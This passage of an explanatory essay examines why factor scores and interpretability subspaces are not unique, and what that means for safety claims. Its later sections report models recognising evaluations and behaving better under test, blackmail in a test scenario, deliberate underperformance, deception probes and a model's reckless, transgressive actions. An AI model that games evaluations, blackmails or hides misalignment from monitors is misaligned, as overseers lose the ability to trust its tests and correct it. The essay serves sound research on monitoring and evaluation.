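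Published factors don't always reach them. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 between estimated scores and a general tendency towards mental disorder in 18-year-olds, so the minimum correlation between two valid versions of that factor is 0.38 to 0.58. For narrower factors that exclude the general one, the reported correlations were 0.65 to 0.80, which puts the minimum at about −0.15 to 0.28. The study describes all these reported values as acceptable.

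The distribution of u is also undetermined. Johnson compares a symmetric u with a heavily skewed one, keeping the loadings and test scores identical. The skewed u implies a small group of exceptionally able people, with no matching group at the low end. Two groups of people could even have different factors behind the same loadings.

### One hidden cause or infinitely many?

Charles Spearman believed that correlations between school subjects and mental tests revealed a general intelligence, which he called g. In a 1928 review of Spearman's *The Abilities of Man*, the mathematician Edwin B. Wilson objected that several different constructed factors could serve as g. Even if the correlations showed that one factor was enough, they didn't determine which quantity it was or who had more of it.

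Peter Schönemann revived the question in the 1970s. One solution, which he developed with James Steiger, was to replace factors with components. Components are weighted sums of the test scores, so they have a definite value for each person. But Steiger (1994) notes in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* that the parts of the test scores that remain after the components are removed are correlated, so components summarise the tests without fully explaining why the tests correlate.

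David Bartholomew thought in the 1980s that the critics were treating ordinary uncertainty as a paradox. On his view, the factor is a random variable, and the test scores narrow it to a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each value given those scores. If everything is Gaussian, Ann's factor value has a posterior mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.69. She has one value, but two tests are too few to determine it precisely, much as a scale with a large error leaves a person's weight uncertain.

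McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, had already argued that a factor is uniquely defined even though its numerical values are indeterminate, and that Guttman's measure doesn't fit the model's basis in probability theory. His argument has some merit, because Guttman's measure compares the two most opposed candidates, which for two tests correlate at 0.06. Two candidates whose leftover parts are independent of each other correlate at ρ², which for two tests is 0.53.

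Michael Maraun's 1996 target article took the other side, and the journal printed it with replies from both sides of the debate. Maraun argued that the model's equations are the only criterion for whether a variable is a common factor of a set of tests, and that infinitely many variables satisfy them. On his view, people who speak of the one real factor behind the scores are adding the idea of a hidden cause, which the equations don't contain. His later *Myths and confusions* (2003) lists the belief that a latent variable model works as a "detector" among the myths of the field.

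One critic replied that if indeterminacy is a reason to drop the factor model, it is also a reason to drop most psychological measurement, including item response theory, a family of models used to infer ability from answers to individual questions. Ward's *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* supports this point by showing that the "true scores" behind ordinary reliability estimates are indeterminate in the same way. The critic's remedy was to define a trait by a whole domain of behaviour, which the existing tests only sample. A psychologist who can say which further tests would belong to that domain has a concept of the trait that doesn't depend on the first few tests.

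Steiger considers the appeal to a domain circular when the domain is defined only by its tests sharing the factor. If a larger study produces the same loadings, it determines the factor only as far as its own tests allow. If the loadings differ, the analyst can always say that the new tests came from the wrong domain. In Johnson's example, four tests involve mentally rotating objects, and a fifth requires people to work out where they are in a described scene. The factor behind all five might still be mental rotation, or it might now be spatial reasoning in general, and there may be no fact that settles which it is.

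Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about whether anything outside the equations picks out one variable. Suppose all the tests depend on how long each student slept, and nobody recorded it. Hours of sleep is still a definite quantity, the tests are incomplete evidence about it, and Bartholomew's description is right. If the factor is only whatever explains the correlations, Maraun's description is right. Much of the argument over g was about which of these cases it belonged to, and we can't determine that by factor analysis.

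### What happens with more tests

Peeters separates three facets of indeterminacy. The estimate is uncertain because it differs from the factor. Its distribution is wrong because it varies less than the factor should. The factor also isn't unique, because infinitely many sets of scores satisfy the model.

A posterior distribution describes the first facet well, and Peeters agrees that researchers should report it, but the other two facets remain. In the two-test example, the posterior means have a variance of 0.53 where the model requires 1, so they are not a valid set of factor scores. Many other sets are still plausible. Peeters illustrates this for ρ² = 0.5 with two score distributions centred on the ends of the 95% interval, one mostly negative and the other mostly positive. This illustration is weaker than the argument because it moves everyone's score in the same direction. That gives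 the factor a mean far from zero, which violates the model, and a posterior that treats people as independent would make such a joint shift extremely unlikely.

Peeters's main result is that all three facets disappear together as the number of tests grows. For one factor and uncorrelated specific parts, the reason is visible in a formula:

1 − ρ² = 1/(1 + Σᵢ λᵢ²/(1 − λᵢ²)).

Each test adds the ratio of its shared variance to its specific variance to the sum. A loading of 0.6 adds 0.56 and a loading of 0.1 adds 0.01, so 891 tests with loadings of 0.1 determine the factor as well as 16 with loadings of 0.6. The factor approaches full determinacy only if the sum grows without limit. If successive tests added ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the sum would never reach 1, so ρ² would stay below 0.5 and Guttman's bound below zero however many tests there were.

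The theorem covers several factors, which may be correlated. It requires that the number of factors stays finite, that each factor affects a fixed share of the tests, and that the non-zero loadings, measured against the specific variation, never fall below some positive minimum. The factors need not be Gaussian. Peeters also proves that if every test has some specific part, only an infinite number of tests removes the indeterminacy completely. Otherwise a single test could be enough, because a test with no specific part and only one factor equals that factor up to scale. Krijnen, Dijkstra and Gill (1998), in *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis*, give exact conditions for a finite number of tests.

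The idea that the arbitrary part vanishes with enough tests goes back to H. T. H. Piaggio in the 1930s, so Steiger's complaint of circularity was already aimed at arguments of this kind. The complaint applies here too, because the theorem assumes that thousands of further measurements depend on the same few factors and can't show that they do. Peeters argues pragmatically that a successful projection is reason enough to believe in the factor, whether or not it has a name, but concedes that the model may not suit ordinary questionnaires.

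### What carries over to hidden states

Researchers who study a network record its whole hidden state h. Once they have chosen a subspace, they can compute the state's coordinates in it exactly, as Pᵀh, for any input, with no u to fill in. In Steiger's terms, the coordinates that DAS finds are components, not factors. Factor score indeterminacy is therefore no objection to the claim that swapping eight particular coordinates changes the month in a model's answer.

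Peeters makes a similar distinction within machine learning, between latent variables that a model infers as causes of its data and those that a network computes from its input. The hidden states of an ordinary language model are of the second kind. Variational autoencoders, which learn to generate data from hidden causes, have the first kind. They sometimes suffer from "posterior collapse", in which observing the data doesn't change the distribution of the hidden causes. Peeters interprets this as extreme factor indeterminacy. With ρ = 0, Guttman's bound is −1, so two equally valid hidden causes can be exact opposites.

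The problem returns when a researcher claims that the coordinates measure something, such as honesty. A model's honesty depends on how its statement relates to what it takes to be true, and a given projection may track that relation only partly. The bound then applies without any factor model, since it holds for any two variables that have the same correlation with a third. If the projection correlates 0.8 with honesty, another property can also correlate 0.8 with the projection and only 0.28 with honesty. Similarly, a yes-or-no detector might match both honesty and whether the listener will accept the answer in 90% of cases each, while those two properties differ in up to 20% of cases.

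The researcher is better off than Spearman if she can say what honesty is without referring to the projection. She can then construct cases in which she knows the answer and check the readings against them, like someone who can find out how long some of the students slept. If she called the direction "honesty" because the examples at one end looked honest, she is in the position Maraun describes and has no basis beyond the label for choosing honesty over a similar concept. Labelled cases also let her check the readings only in the situations they cover, so two monitors can pass the same checks and disagree on new inputs.

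Factor analysts have also tried using outside information. *Identification of Factor Scores by Regression with External Variables* discusses an earlier method that assumes people fall into a few clusters with similar factor scores, and chooses the arbitrary part of the scores to match those clusters. This makes the scores unique, but they are only as trustworthy as the assumption about clusters.

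Some uses of a projection don't require the concept itself to be determined. In *Semi-supervised empirical Bayes group-regularized factor regression*, Münch, van de Wiel and colleagues (2021) predict medical outcomes from factors. They set aside both rotation and factor indeterminacy because neither plays a major role in prediction. Someone who uses a direction only to predict whether a model will refuse a request can also set both aside, as long as new requests resemble the old ones.

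### Do thousands of neurons solve it?

One could apply Peeters's theorem to a network by treating each neuron as a test. If honesty had a loading of only 0.1 on each of 4,096 neurons, and everything else in them were uncorrelated across neurons, ρ² would be 0.98 and Guttman's bound would be 0.95.

But the number of neurons is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Suppose one neuron carries the concept and an equal amount of unrelated variation, so that ρ² = 0.5, and the other 4,095 carry only unrelated variation of the same size. Rotating the state can spread the concept evenly over all 4,096 neurons. Every neuron then has a non-zero loading, but ρ² is still 0.5 because a rotation adds no information. Each loading is only 1/64 of the original neuron's and would be smaller still in a wider layer, which violates the requirement of a minimum loading. Some concepts in real networks probably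 do have a strong effect on many neurons, but counting the neurons involved doesn't show which concepts these are.

Peeters's assumption that there are fewer than half as many factors as measurements is also doubtful. The sparse autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama have 131,000 features, and if even a small fraction of those are separate causes of the hidden state, there are too many factors for a layer of 4,096 neurons. Peeters suggests a partial check: whether the inverse of the measurements' covariance matrix is nearly diagonal. For hidden states, the result of this check also depends on the choice of axes, because rotating them can make a diagonal matrix non-diagonal.

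A more serious difficulty is that neurons can share their errors. Suppose every neuron contains 0.6 times honesty, 0.4 times an unrelated tendency to sound confident, and some noise of its own. Averaging thousands of neurons removes the noise but leaves the mixture. Its squared correlation with honesty is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69, so Guttman's bound stays at 0.38 however wide the layer is. Peeters's assumptions exclude this case because the two loadings are in the same proportion in every neuron. If some neurons mixed the two in other proportions, the state would contain enough information to separate them, but the researcher would still need examples of honest hesitation and confident lying to learn which combination corresponds to honesty.

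## What could single out one subspace?

Honesty and confidence usually occur together, but examples of honest hesitation and confident lying can separate them. Researchers can likewise distinguish competing subspaces by designing swaps for which the subspaces predict different outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, describes this as asking richer questions of the network. It also proposes allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Both remedies add assumptions, and different assumptions can favour different subspaces.

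### Several contrasts for one variable

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether an assumption makes a claim true, makes it false or leaves it undetermined. If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA", the answer is False. They hypothesised that a model checks whether the two sentences describe the same event and, if so, whether their polarities agree, meaning that both affirm the event or both deny it.

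Suppose a DAS subspace appears to hold the polarity of the claim. One test uses the pair above as the base and a source that differs only in that its claim denies the visit. The source's answer is True, and swapping its claim polarity into the base should also give True. But a subspace that merely copies the source's answer passes this test too. Doan and colleagues therefore add a source that reverses both sentences, so that its assumption affirms the visit, its claim denies it, and its answer is False. Moving only its claim polarity into the base should still give True, because both sentences then deny the visit, whereas a subspace that copies the answer would give False. A further source reverses only the assumption, and swapping in its claim polarity should leave the base's answer unchanged.

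They score each subspace by its worst contrast because an average can hide a failure. For example, two contrasts at 100% and one at 13% average 71%. In Qwen3-8B, the best subspace for claim polarity had a worst score of 88.1% at the last word of the claim, but only 13.3% at the position where the model gives its answer.

The subspace for agreement between the polarities scored 99.9% at the end of the claim, but it could instead have encoded whether the answer is True. The two always coincide when the events match, so no swap between matching pairs can separate them. Doan and colleagues then used sources whose events did not match. If the source had the same agreement value as the base, the swap should have preserved the answer, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the model and position. If the source had the opposite value, the answer reversed more than 99% of the time,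 as predicted. A researcher who ran only the second test would have reported almost perfect transfer. Doan and colleagues therefore say that DAS finds directions with causal effects, "not unique intrinsic variables".

They also froze the agreement subspace, which they had trained only on "did not", and tested it on other forms of negation. It scored at least 98.3% when they swapped between "did not" and forms such as "never" and "failed to". On 620 natural examples from the MNLI collection, swaps moved the model's preference between True and False in the predicted direction 84% to 95% of the time. The subspace therefore probably doesn't track the word "not", but other subspaces might transfer equally well.

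### Leaving other attributes unchanged

RAVEL, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, also tests whether a swap leaves other attributes unchanged. Swapping the continent from Tokyo into Paris should change the model's answer to "Paris is in the continent of", but the model should still say that people in Paris speak French. The Cause score is the share of swaps that give the intended attribute its source value. The Iso score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, and the overall score is the average of the two. Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. A multi-task version, MDAS, adds a loss term for each attribute that should stay the same.

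The three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues shows how this requirement removes solutions. Suppose the network has an extra output that copies the second neuron, which is always 0 on ordinary inputs, and every swap must leave that output at 0. A successful swap along the direction (v1, v2, v3) changes the extra output in proportion to v2, so v2 must be 0. Only two lines from the closed curve of exact solutions remain, those along the third neuron and the input weights, so the diagonal is ruled out. Isolation removes the other solutions only because the extra output depends on the dormant second neuron. It does not constrain filler directions that affect no output.

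Huang and colleagues obtained these overall scores on Llama2-7B, using the best layer for each method:

| Method | New entities | New prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A swap that changed nothing would score about 50%, because it would have perfect isolation and no causal effect. Replacing the whole state does worse than this, and ordinary DAS does only about seven points better. Swapping the DAS subspace for a city's continent also changed the model's answer for its time zone 62% of the time. MDAS removed most of these side effects, but neither it nor the other four supervised methods could separate country from language or latitude from longitude.

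These failures may reflect how the model works. If it derives a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language, and the isolation requirement would reject the right subspace. The requirement assumes that the model stores the attributes separately, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

A search can also achieve isolation by giving up most of the causal effect. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained MDAS to isolate language in Llama-3.1-8B and measured an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. About 10% of city pairs passed in both swap directions, and most of these pairs shared a language. Within the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups, IIA was about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS had isolated language by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters. That conclusion may be too strong, because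 swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also pass.

### Swapping both ways

Checking both directions matters because a pair can pass one way and fail the other. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons. At one location, DAS had an IIA of about 0.78 for the final answer. Suppose the subspace there holds only C. In one input, A and B are true and C is false. In another, A is false and C is true. Both have the answer True, so copying the answer from either input into the other should leave it True. Copying C from the second input into the first also leaves it True, but copying C from the first into the second makes it False.

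This explanation also fits the score. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a subspace that holds only C would have an IIA of about 0.81 for the final answer.

Li and colleagues found the problem without assuming it. They drew a graph with an edge between any two inputs that passed in both directions, then searched for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs had an edge. In the main group, A and B were never both true, so the final answer was C. That suggested "A and B" as a separate variable, and repeating the procedure on it revealed A. The results favoured "(A and B) or C" over "(A or C) and (B or C)", although both formulas give the same output on every input.

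The procedure works best on imperfect explanations, because their failures show what is missing. If two subspaces pass on every pair in both directions, their graphs are identical and give no reason to choose one subspace over the other.

### Changing what the search aims for

Another remedy is to change the training objective. In the three-neuron network, training with cross-entropy on inputs of +1 and −1 singles out one line, but swapping along it overshoots the network's own effect. Training the swap to match that effect instead, for example by reproducing the output probabilities on the source input, corrects the overshoot but brings back the whole curve of exact solutions.

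The penalty for unnatural states in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* can do more. For a swapped state ĥ, let h* be the average of natural states with the variable values that the algorithm predicts. The penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*).

When the source is 5 and the base is 1, h* in the three-neuron network is (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which is 4 away from h*, and swapping along the diagonal gives (3, 2, 1), which is 4.9 away. Only swapping along the line of the input weights gives h* exactly, so minimising this penalty alone singles out that line.

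But other requirements favour other lines. The last column of this table shows the results of the earlier test with extra inputs on which the first neuron stays at 0.

| Direction | Extra output unchanged | Reaches the natural state | Exact on the extra inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | yes | no | yes |
| Diagonal | no | no | no |
| Input weights | yes | yes | no |
| Output weights | no | no | yes |

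All four directions are exact on the original inputs. Isolation and the extra inputs together select the third neuron, while closeness to natural states selects the input weights, which include the disconnected first neuron. The input weights describe how the input changes the state, and the output weights describe how the network uses that state. A researcher has to decide which she is asking about before she can call either answer wrong.

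The paper also tests a version of the penalty that compares the states only inside the learned subspaces. On artificial data, this version brought the swapped states closer to natural ones than ordinary DAS did. The earth mover's distance (the average distance needed to move one cloud of points onto the other) was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and IIA was above 99% for both. In the three-neuron network, however, this version would not rule out any line, because a swap along any line gives the base the source's coordinate on that line, and h* has the same coordinate.

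### Are some axes special?

If a network has natural axes, researchers could prefer subspaces that line up with them. The neurons in a ReLU layer provide such axes, because applying ReLU along rotated axes can give a different result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

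In many transformers, by contrast, the entire residual stream can rotate without changing the model's function, as *ARO* (2026) explains. The residual stream is the hidden state that a transformer passes from layer to layer, with each component adding its output. These transformers normalise it with RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation preserves this value, so rotating and normalising give the same result in either order. (RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned scale, but one can move those scales into the next weight matrices.) To keep the function unchanged, the same rotation has to apply to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, including the embeddings and the output layer.

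Because of this symmetry, the model's inputs and outputs alone give no reason to prefer the original neurons of the residual stream. The symmetry does not create the competing DAS solutions, though, because rotating the model rotates all of them together and keeps the principal angles between them the same.

Training may still favour certain axes because of the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. If the gradient is (1, 0.1), ordinary gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam's first step is equally long along both. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves only along that axis. So the direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of gradient descent.

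*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters after randomly rotating the parameter space, and Adam did significantly worse than without the rotation. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that a ResNet-50 image classifier trained about equally well with or without rotation. In the transformer it tested, rotating the value layers, which determine what information attention copies, did the most harm. These experiments rotated parameters, so they do not show that concepts line up with axes of the hidden state.

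In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested rotations that don't change the function a network computes. An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, so rotating both matrices together leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function but had differently rotated heads, and they were trained on the same data in the same order. As a control for rounding error, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million.

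Under Adam, the rotated pairs diverged about 10,000 times as much as the control pairs at the first step. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, and under a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all parameters, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the control pairs. This is strong evidence that the result of training with Adam depends on axes that have no effect on the function the network computes. Singh tested the axes inside attention heads, but not those of the residual stream.

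DAS has the same kind of symmetry, because its loss depends on the matrix P only through PPᵀ. If two searches start from the same subspace with different axes, Adam could still take them to different subspaces. Doan and colleagues, for example, trained DAS with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Nobody appears to have measured how much the starting axes matter, and the step that keeps P's columns orthonormal may change their effect. An optimiser that respects the symmetry would remove this source of variation, but different starting subspaces could still lead to different solutions.

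### What identifiability theorems need

Causal representation learning studies when data determine the hidden variables that produced them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, state the basic result that no method can recover these variables from unlabelled observations alone without additional structure. Results showing that recovery is possible each assume some such structure, and they usually leave the order and scale of the variables undetermined.

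One option is to assume that the variables are independent, which makes a linear code identifiable if at most one of them is Gaussian, as in independent component analysis. The attributes in RAVEL are not independent, since a city's country determines its continent. Another option is to assume a form of sparsity, such as the anchor assumption from factor analysis. For a hidden state, the anchor assumption would require each variable to have at least two neurons that encode only that variable, and there is little reason to expect such neurons.

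Paired inputs are more promising. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the changes are diverse enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it cannot separate them.

The earlier two-variable state (p + 0.6q, 0.8q) shows why. Pairs that differ only in p differ along (1, 0), and pairs that differ only in q differ along (0.6, 0.8). With both kinds of pair, a researcher can recover p and q, apart from their order and scale. One kind of change per variable is therefore enough in this noiseless linear case. If p and q always change by the same amount, every pair differs along (1.6, 0.8), and the researcher cannot tell how to divide that change between p and q. More generally, Joshi and colleagues say that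 identification typically requires observations under several interventions on the hidden variables.

Even when the conditions hold, the recovered directions may not be perpendicular, as in this example, so DAS, which uses an ordinary rotation, may be unable to represent them. The theorems also cover only how the state encodes a variable, so a researcher still has to intervene to learn whether the network uses it. In the three-neuron network, the inputs change the state along the input weights, which changes the first neuron even though that neuron has no effect on the output.

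### Controls and uncertainty

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests found apparent brain activity. An interpretability paper named after the salmon recommends running each analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism. The simplest control is the same architecture with random weights. Others include reinitialising a single block, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained model.

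The random controls also allow a significance test. If the trained network beats all B random ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 controls are enough to get below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such checks need not take much compute. DAS requires more, because a fair comparison needs a new search on each random network. Otherwise, only the trained network would have a subspace fitted to it.

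Beating the controls shows that training matters to the result, but it gives no reason to prefer one of two subspaces that both beat them. In that case, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, or a confidence set when the data are limited. For example, two subspaces that score 88% and 92% on separate samples of 128 pairs could have the same true accuracy. Researchers can't list infinitely many subspaces, but they could run many searches, keep every subspace that scores close to the best, and report the principal angles between them.

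Choosing the simplest explanation, the one with the smallest k that passes, removes filler dimensions but can't decide between the third neuron and the diagonal, which are both one-dimensional. In the paper's own example, a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rate them equally. If some explanation fits perfectly, the researcher can't get a unique answer by dropping tests either, because that never reduces the number of explanations that fit perfectly.

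### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state what makes their evidence point to one mechanism. Their proposal, from May 2026, has five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim.
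3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For DAS, they name two assumptions that a high IIA does not test: that the match between the network and the algorithm is faithful, and that gradient descent has found a real match instead of an artefact. A more specific list might add that the variable occupies a subspace orthogonal to everything else, and that the swap does not activate a dormant pathway.

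Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including the ones that introduced DAS and Boundless DAS. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a performance measure as support for a causal claim, and three partly did so. In a larger audit of 30 papers, none had such a section either. Between 19 and 26 of them used a performance measure in place of an argument about identification, depending on how strictly the coders applied the rule.

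The larger audit adds less evidence than its size suggests. Its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed only weakly on how much each paper disclosed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The smaller audit did examine the main texts, but Lin and Liu acknowledge that it had a single coder and a hand-picked sample.

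They anticipate the objection that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and tests. Disclosure would let readers see whether a unique result came from the data or from a choice such as k = 1, but it would not eliminate any subspace by itself.

### Grouping explanations instead of choosing one

All these remedies try to narrow the set of explanations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead ask when differences between explanations matter. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets them compare two networks without first writing down either network's algorithm.

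The method makes variants of each network by altering components that do not contribute to the task. It then checks whether a network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for any linear transformation. The score is near 1 if neither is consistently closer, and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-coded ways of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. Scores between different sorting methods averaged 0.43, but scores between sorting and counting methods averaged only 0.01, so the score also captures degrees of similarity. On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits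 in the two families. The agreement is only partly independent, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which components to alter.

Grouping helps a researcher learn whether two models solve a task in the same way, but it helps less in choosing where to intervene. A comparison that allows any linear transformation ignores most of what distinguishes one subspace from another, and the method compares whole networks rather than two subspaces in the same network. One could extend the principle to DAS by grouping subspaces whose swaps always have the same effects. The third neuron and the diagonal would then be equivalent for the original output, but not after the network gained an output that depends on the second neuron.

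## Which safety claims does non-uniqueness weaken?

Suppose a researcher has learned a subspace for deception in a language model and later finds a second one that passes the same tests. How much the second subspace matters depends on what she claimed about the first.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Changing this subspace changes how often the model deceives | One subspace that works |
| This is where the model represents deception | No other subspace that does as well |
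| The model doesn't represent deception, or no longer does | Every alternative ruled out |
| A monitor that reads this subspace will catch deception in new situations | Agreement among all equally good subspaces in those situations |

Joshi and colleagues make similar distinctions, using refusal as their example. A classifier that predicts refusal from a layer shows that refusal is decodable there. An intervention that changes refusal shows that it does so under the tested conditions. Neither shows that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The figure is rough because they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. Méloux and colleagues list papers that refer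 to "the circuit" for a task, where the definite article implies that there is only one.

### Changing what a model does

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, and laboratories have used steering vectors to get around this. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the best-known case. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at noticing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

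The vector raised the rate even if a hundred other vectors would have had the same effect. But the DeepMind team interprets the 8% as misalignment that the model had been concealing, which is a claim about why the rate rose.

That reading needs a good control. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that a vector made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually produced blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf produced none, and the model made many remarks about being in a test. The institute's team still believes Anthropic's experiments probably reveal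 real gaming of evaluations, but wants more evidence.

Anthropic is cautious in its system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". It tested several evaluation-awareness vectors and some random controls. In a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic reports that inhibiting one vector, which contrasts testing with conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects on both. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic concluded that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than the tests suggest. It also suggested an alternative explanation, that noticing a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model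 would do the same outside tests. Anthropic did not claim uniqueness. Random controls are also weaker than the bookshelf control, because a contrast between two real sentences is more likely to lie along directions in which hidden states actually vary.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) avoided the question of what a vector means by training a model to behave in a way they had chosen. The model wrote Python type hints during evaluation but not during deployment, so they could check whether steering produced the deployment behaviour, and it did. They claim that a steering vector can do this, and one working vector is enough to support that claim.

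No such check exists for a model whose behaviour in deployment is unknown, and there the vector may combine several things. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) divides Qwen3-32B's remarks about being tested into two kinds. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Suppressing "awareness" could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which kind a vector suppresses more. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* (2026) leaves a similar ambiguity. Steering towards an automated grader may also steer away from a human reviewer, and either could explain why the model behaves worse.

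### Saying where a concept is

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models, and the best probes were more than 90% accurate. They then used iterative null space projection, which removes a probe's direction from the hidden states and trains a new probe on what remains. They found about 20 directions that encode deception in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. They don't claim that any of these directions is unique, and their result is a good reason not to. A single probe trained on such a model finds only one of dozens of directions, so it doesn't identify the only place where the model encodes deception.

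The number of directions found also depends on the probes. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, an input x gives the state (x, 0, x). If the first probe reads the third neuron, removing that neuron leaves (x, 0, 0), and a second probe can still read x from the first neuron, so the procedure finds two directions. If the first probe reads along the input weights (1, 0, 1), removing that direction leaves (0, 0, 0), so the procedure finds only one.

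A direction that reveals a concept also need not influence the output, as the first neuron shows. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* (2026) tests detection and influence separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A direction for evaluation awareness recognised prompts framed as evaluations with an AUROC of about 0.81. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The same direction did not drive deliberate underperformance.

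Research on refusal has moved from one direction to several. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) identifies one direction that mediates refusal. This doesn't rule out others, although the title suggests the direction is unique. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cone made up of several perpendicular directions and all their mixtures with non-negative weights. Every direction in the cone corresponds to refusal. A two-dimensional cone of this kind is a quarter of a plane, so it contains infinitely many directions, up to 90 degrees apart.

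*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 refusal categories. The cosines between them are typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs are close to perpendicular. If every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.5, half of each direction's squared length could lie along one shared direction and the other half along a direction of its own. The paper finds a shared core with additions specific to each category, so the single-direction and multiple-direction accounts of refusal both seem partly right.

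Some claims concern what a model represents but not where. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 report on Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless actions in service of a user's goals, and that its analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The claim about awareness would be true if any part of the hidden state carried the information, so it doesn't require a unique location. It does require that the readings track transgression and not something that usually accompanies it, such as risk or the likelihood of a complaint. Factor analysts face the same problem when they name a factor.

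### Showing that a concept is gone

A researcher removes a direction by setting the state's coordinate along it to zero. The table shows what this does to the state (x, 0, x) for four directions that all pass the swap test exactly. The network's output is twice the second neuron's value plus the third's.

| Removed direction | New state | Output | Can a probe still read x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | (x, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |
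| Diagonal | (x/2, −x/2, x) | 0 | yes |
| Input weights | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | no |
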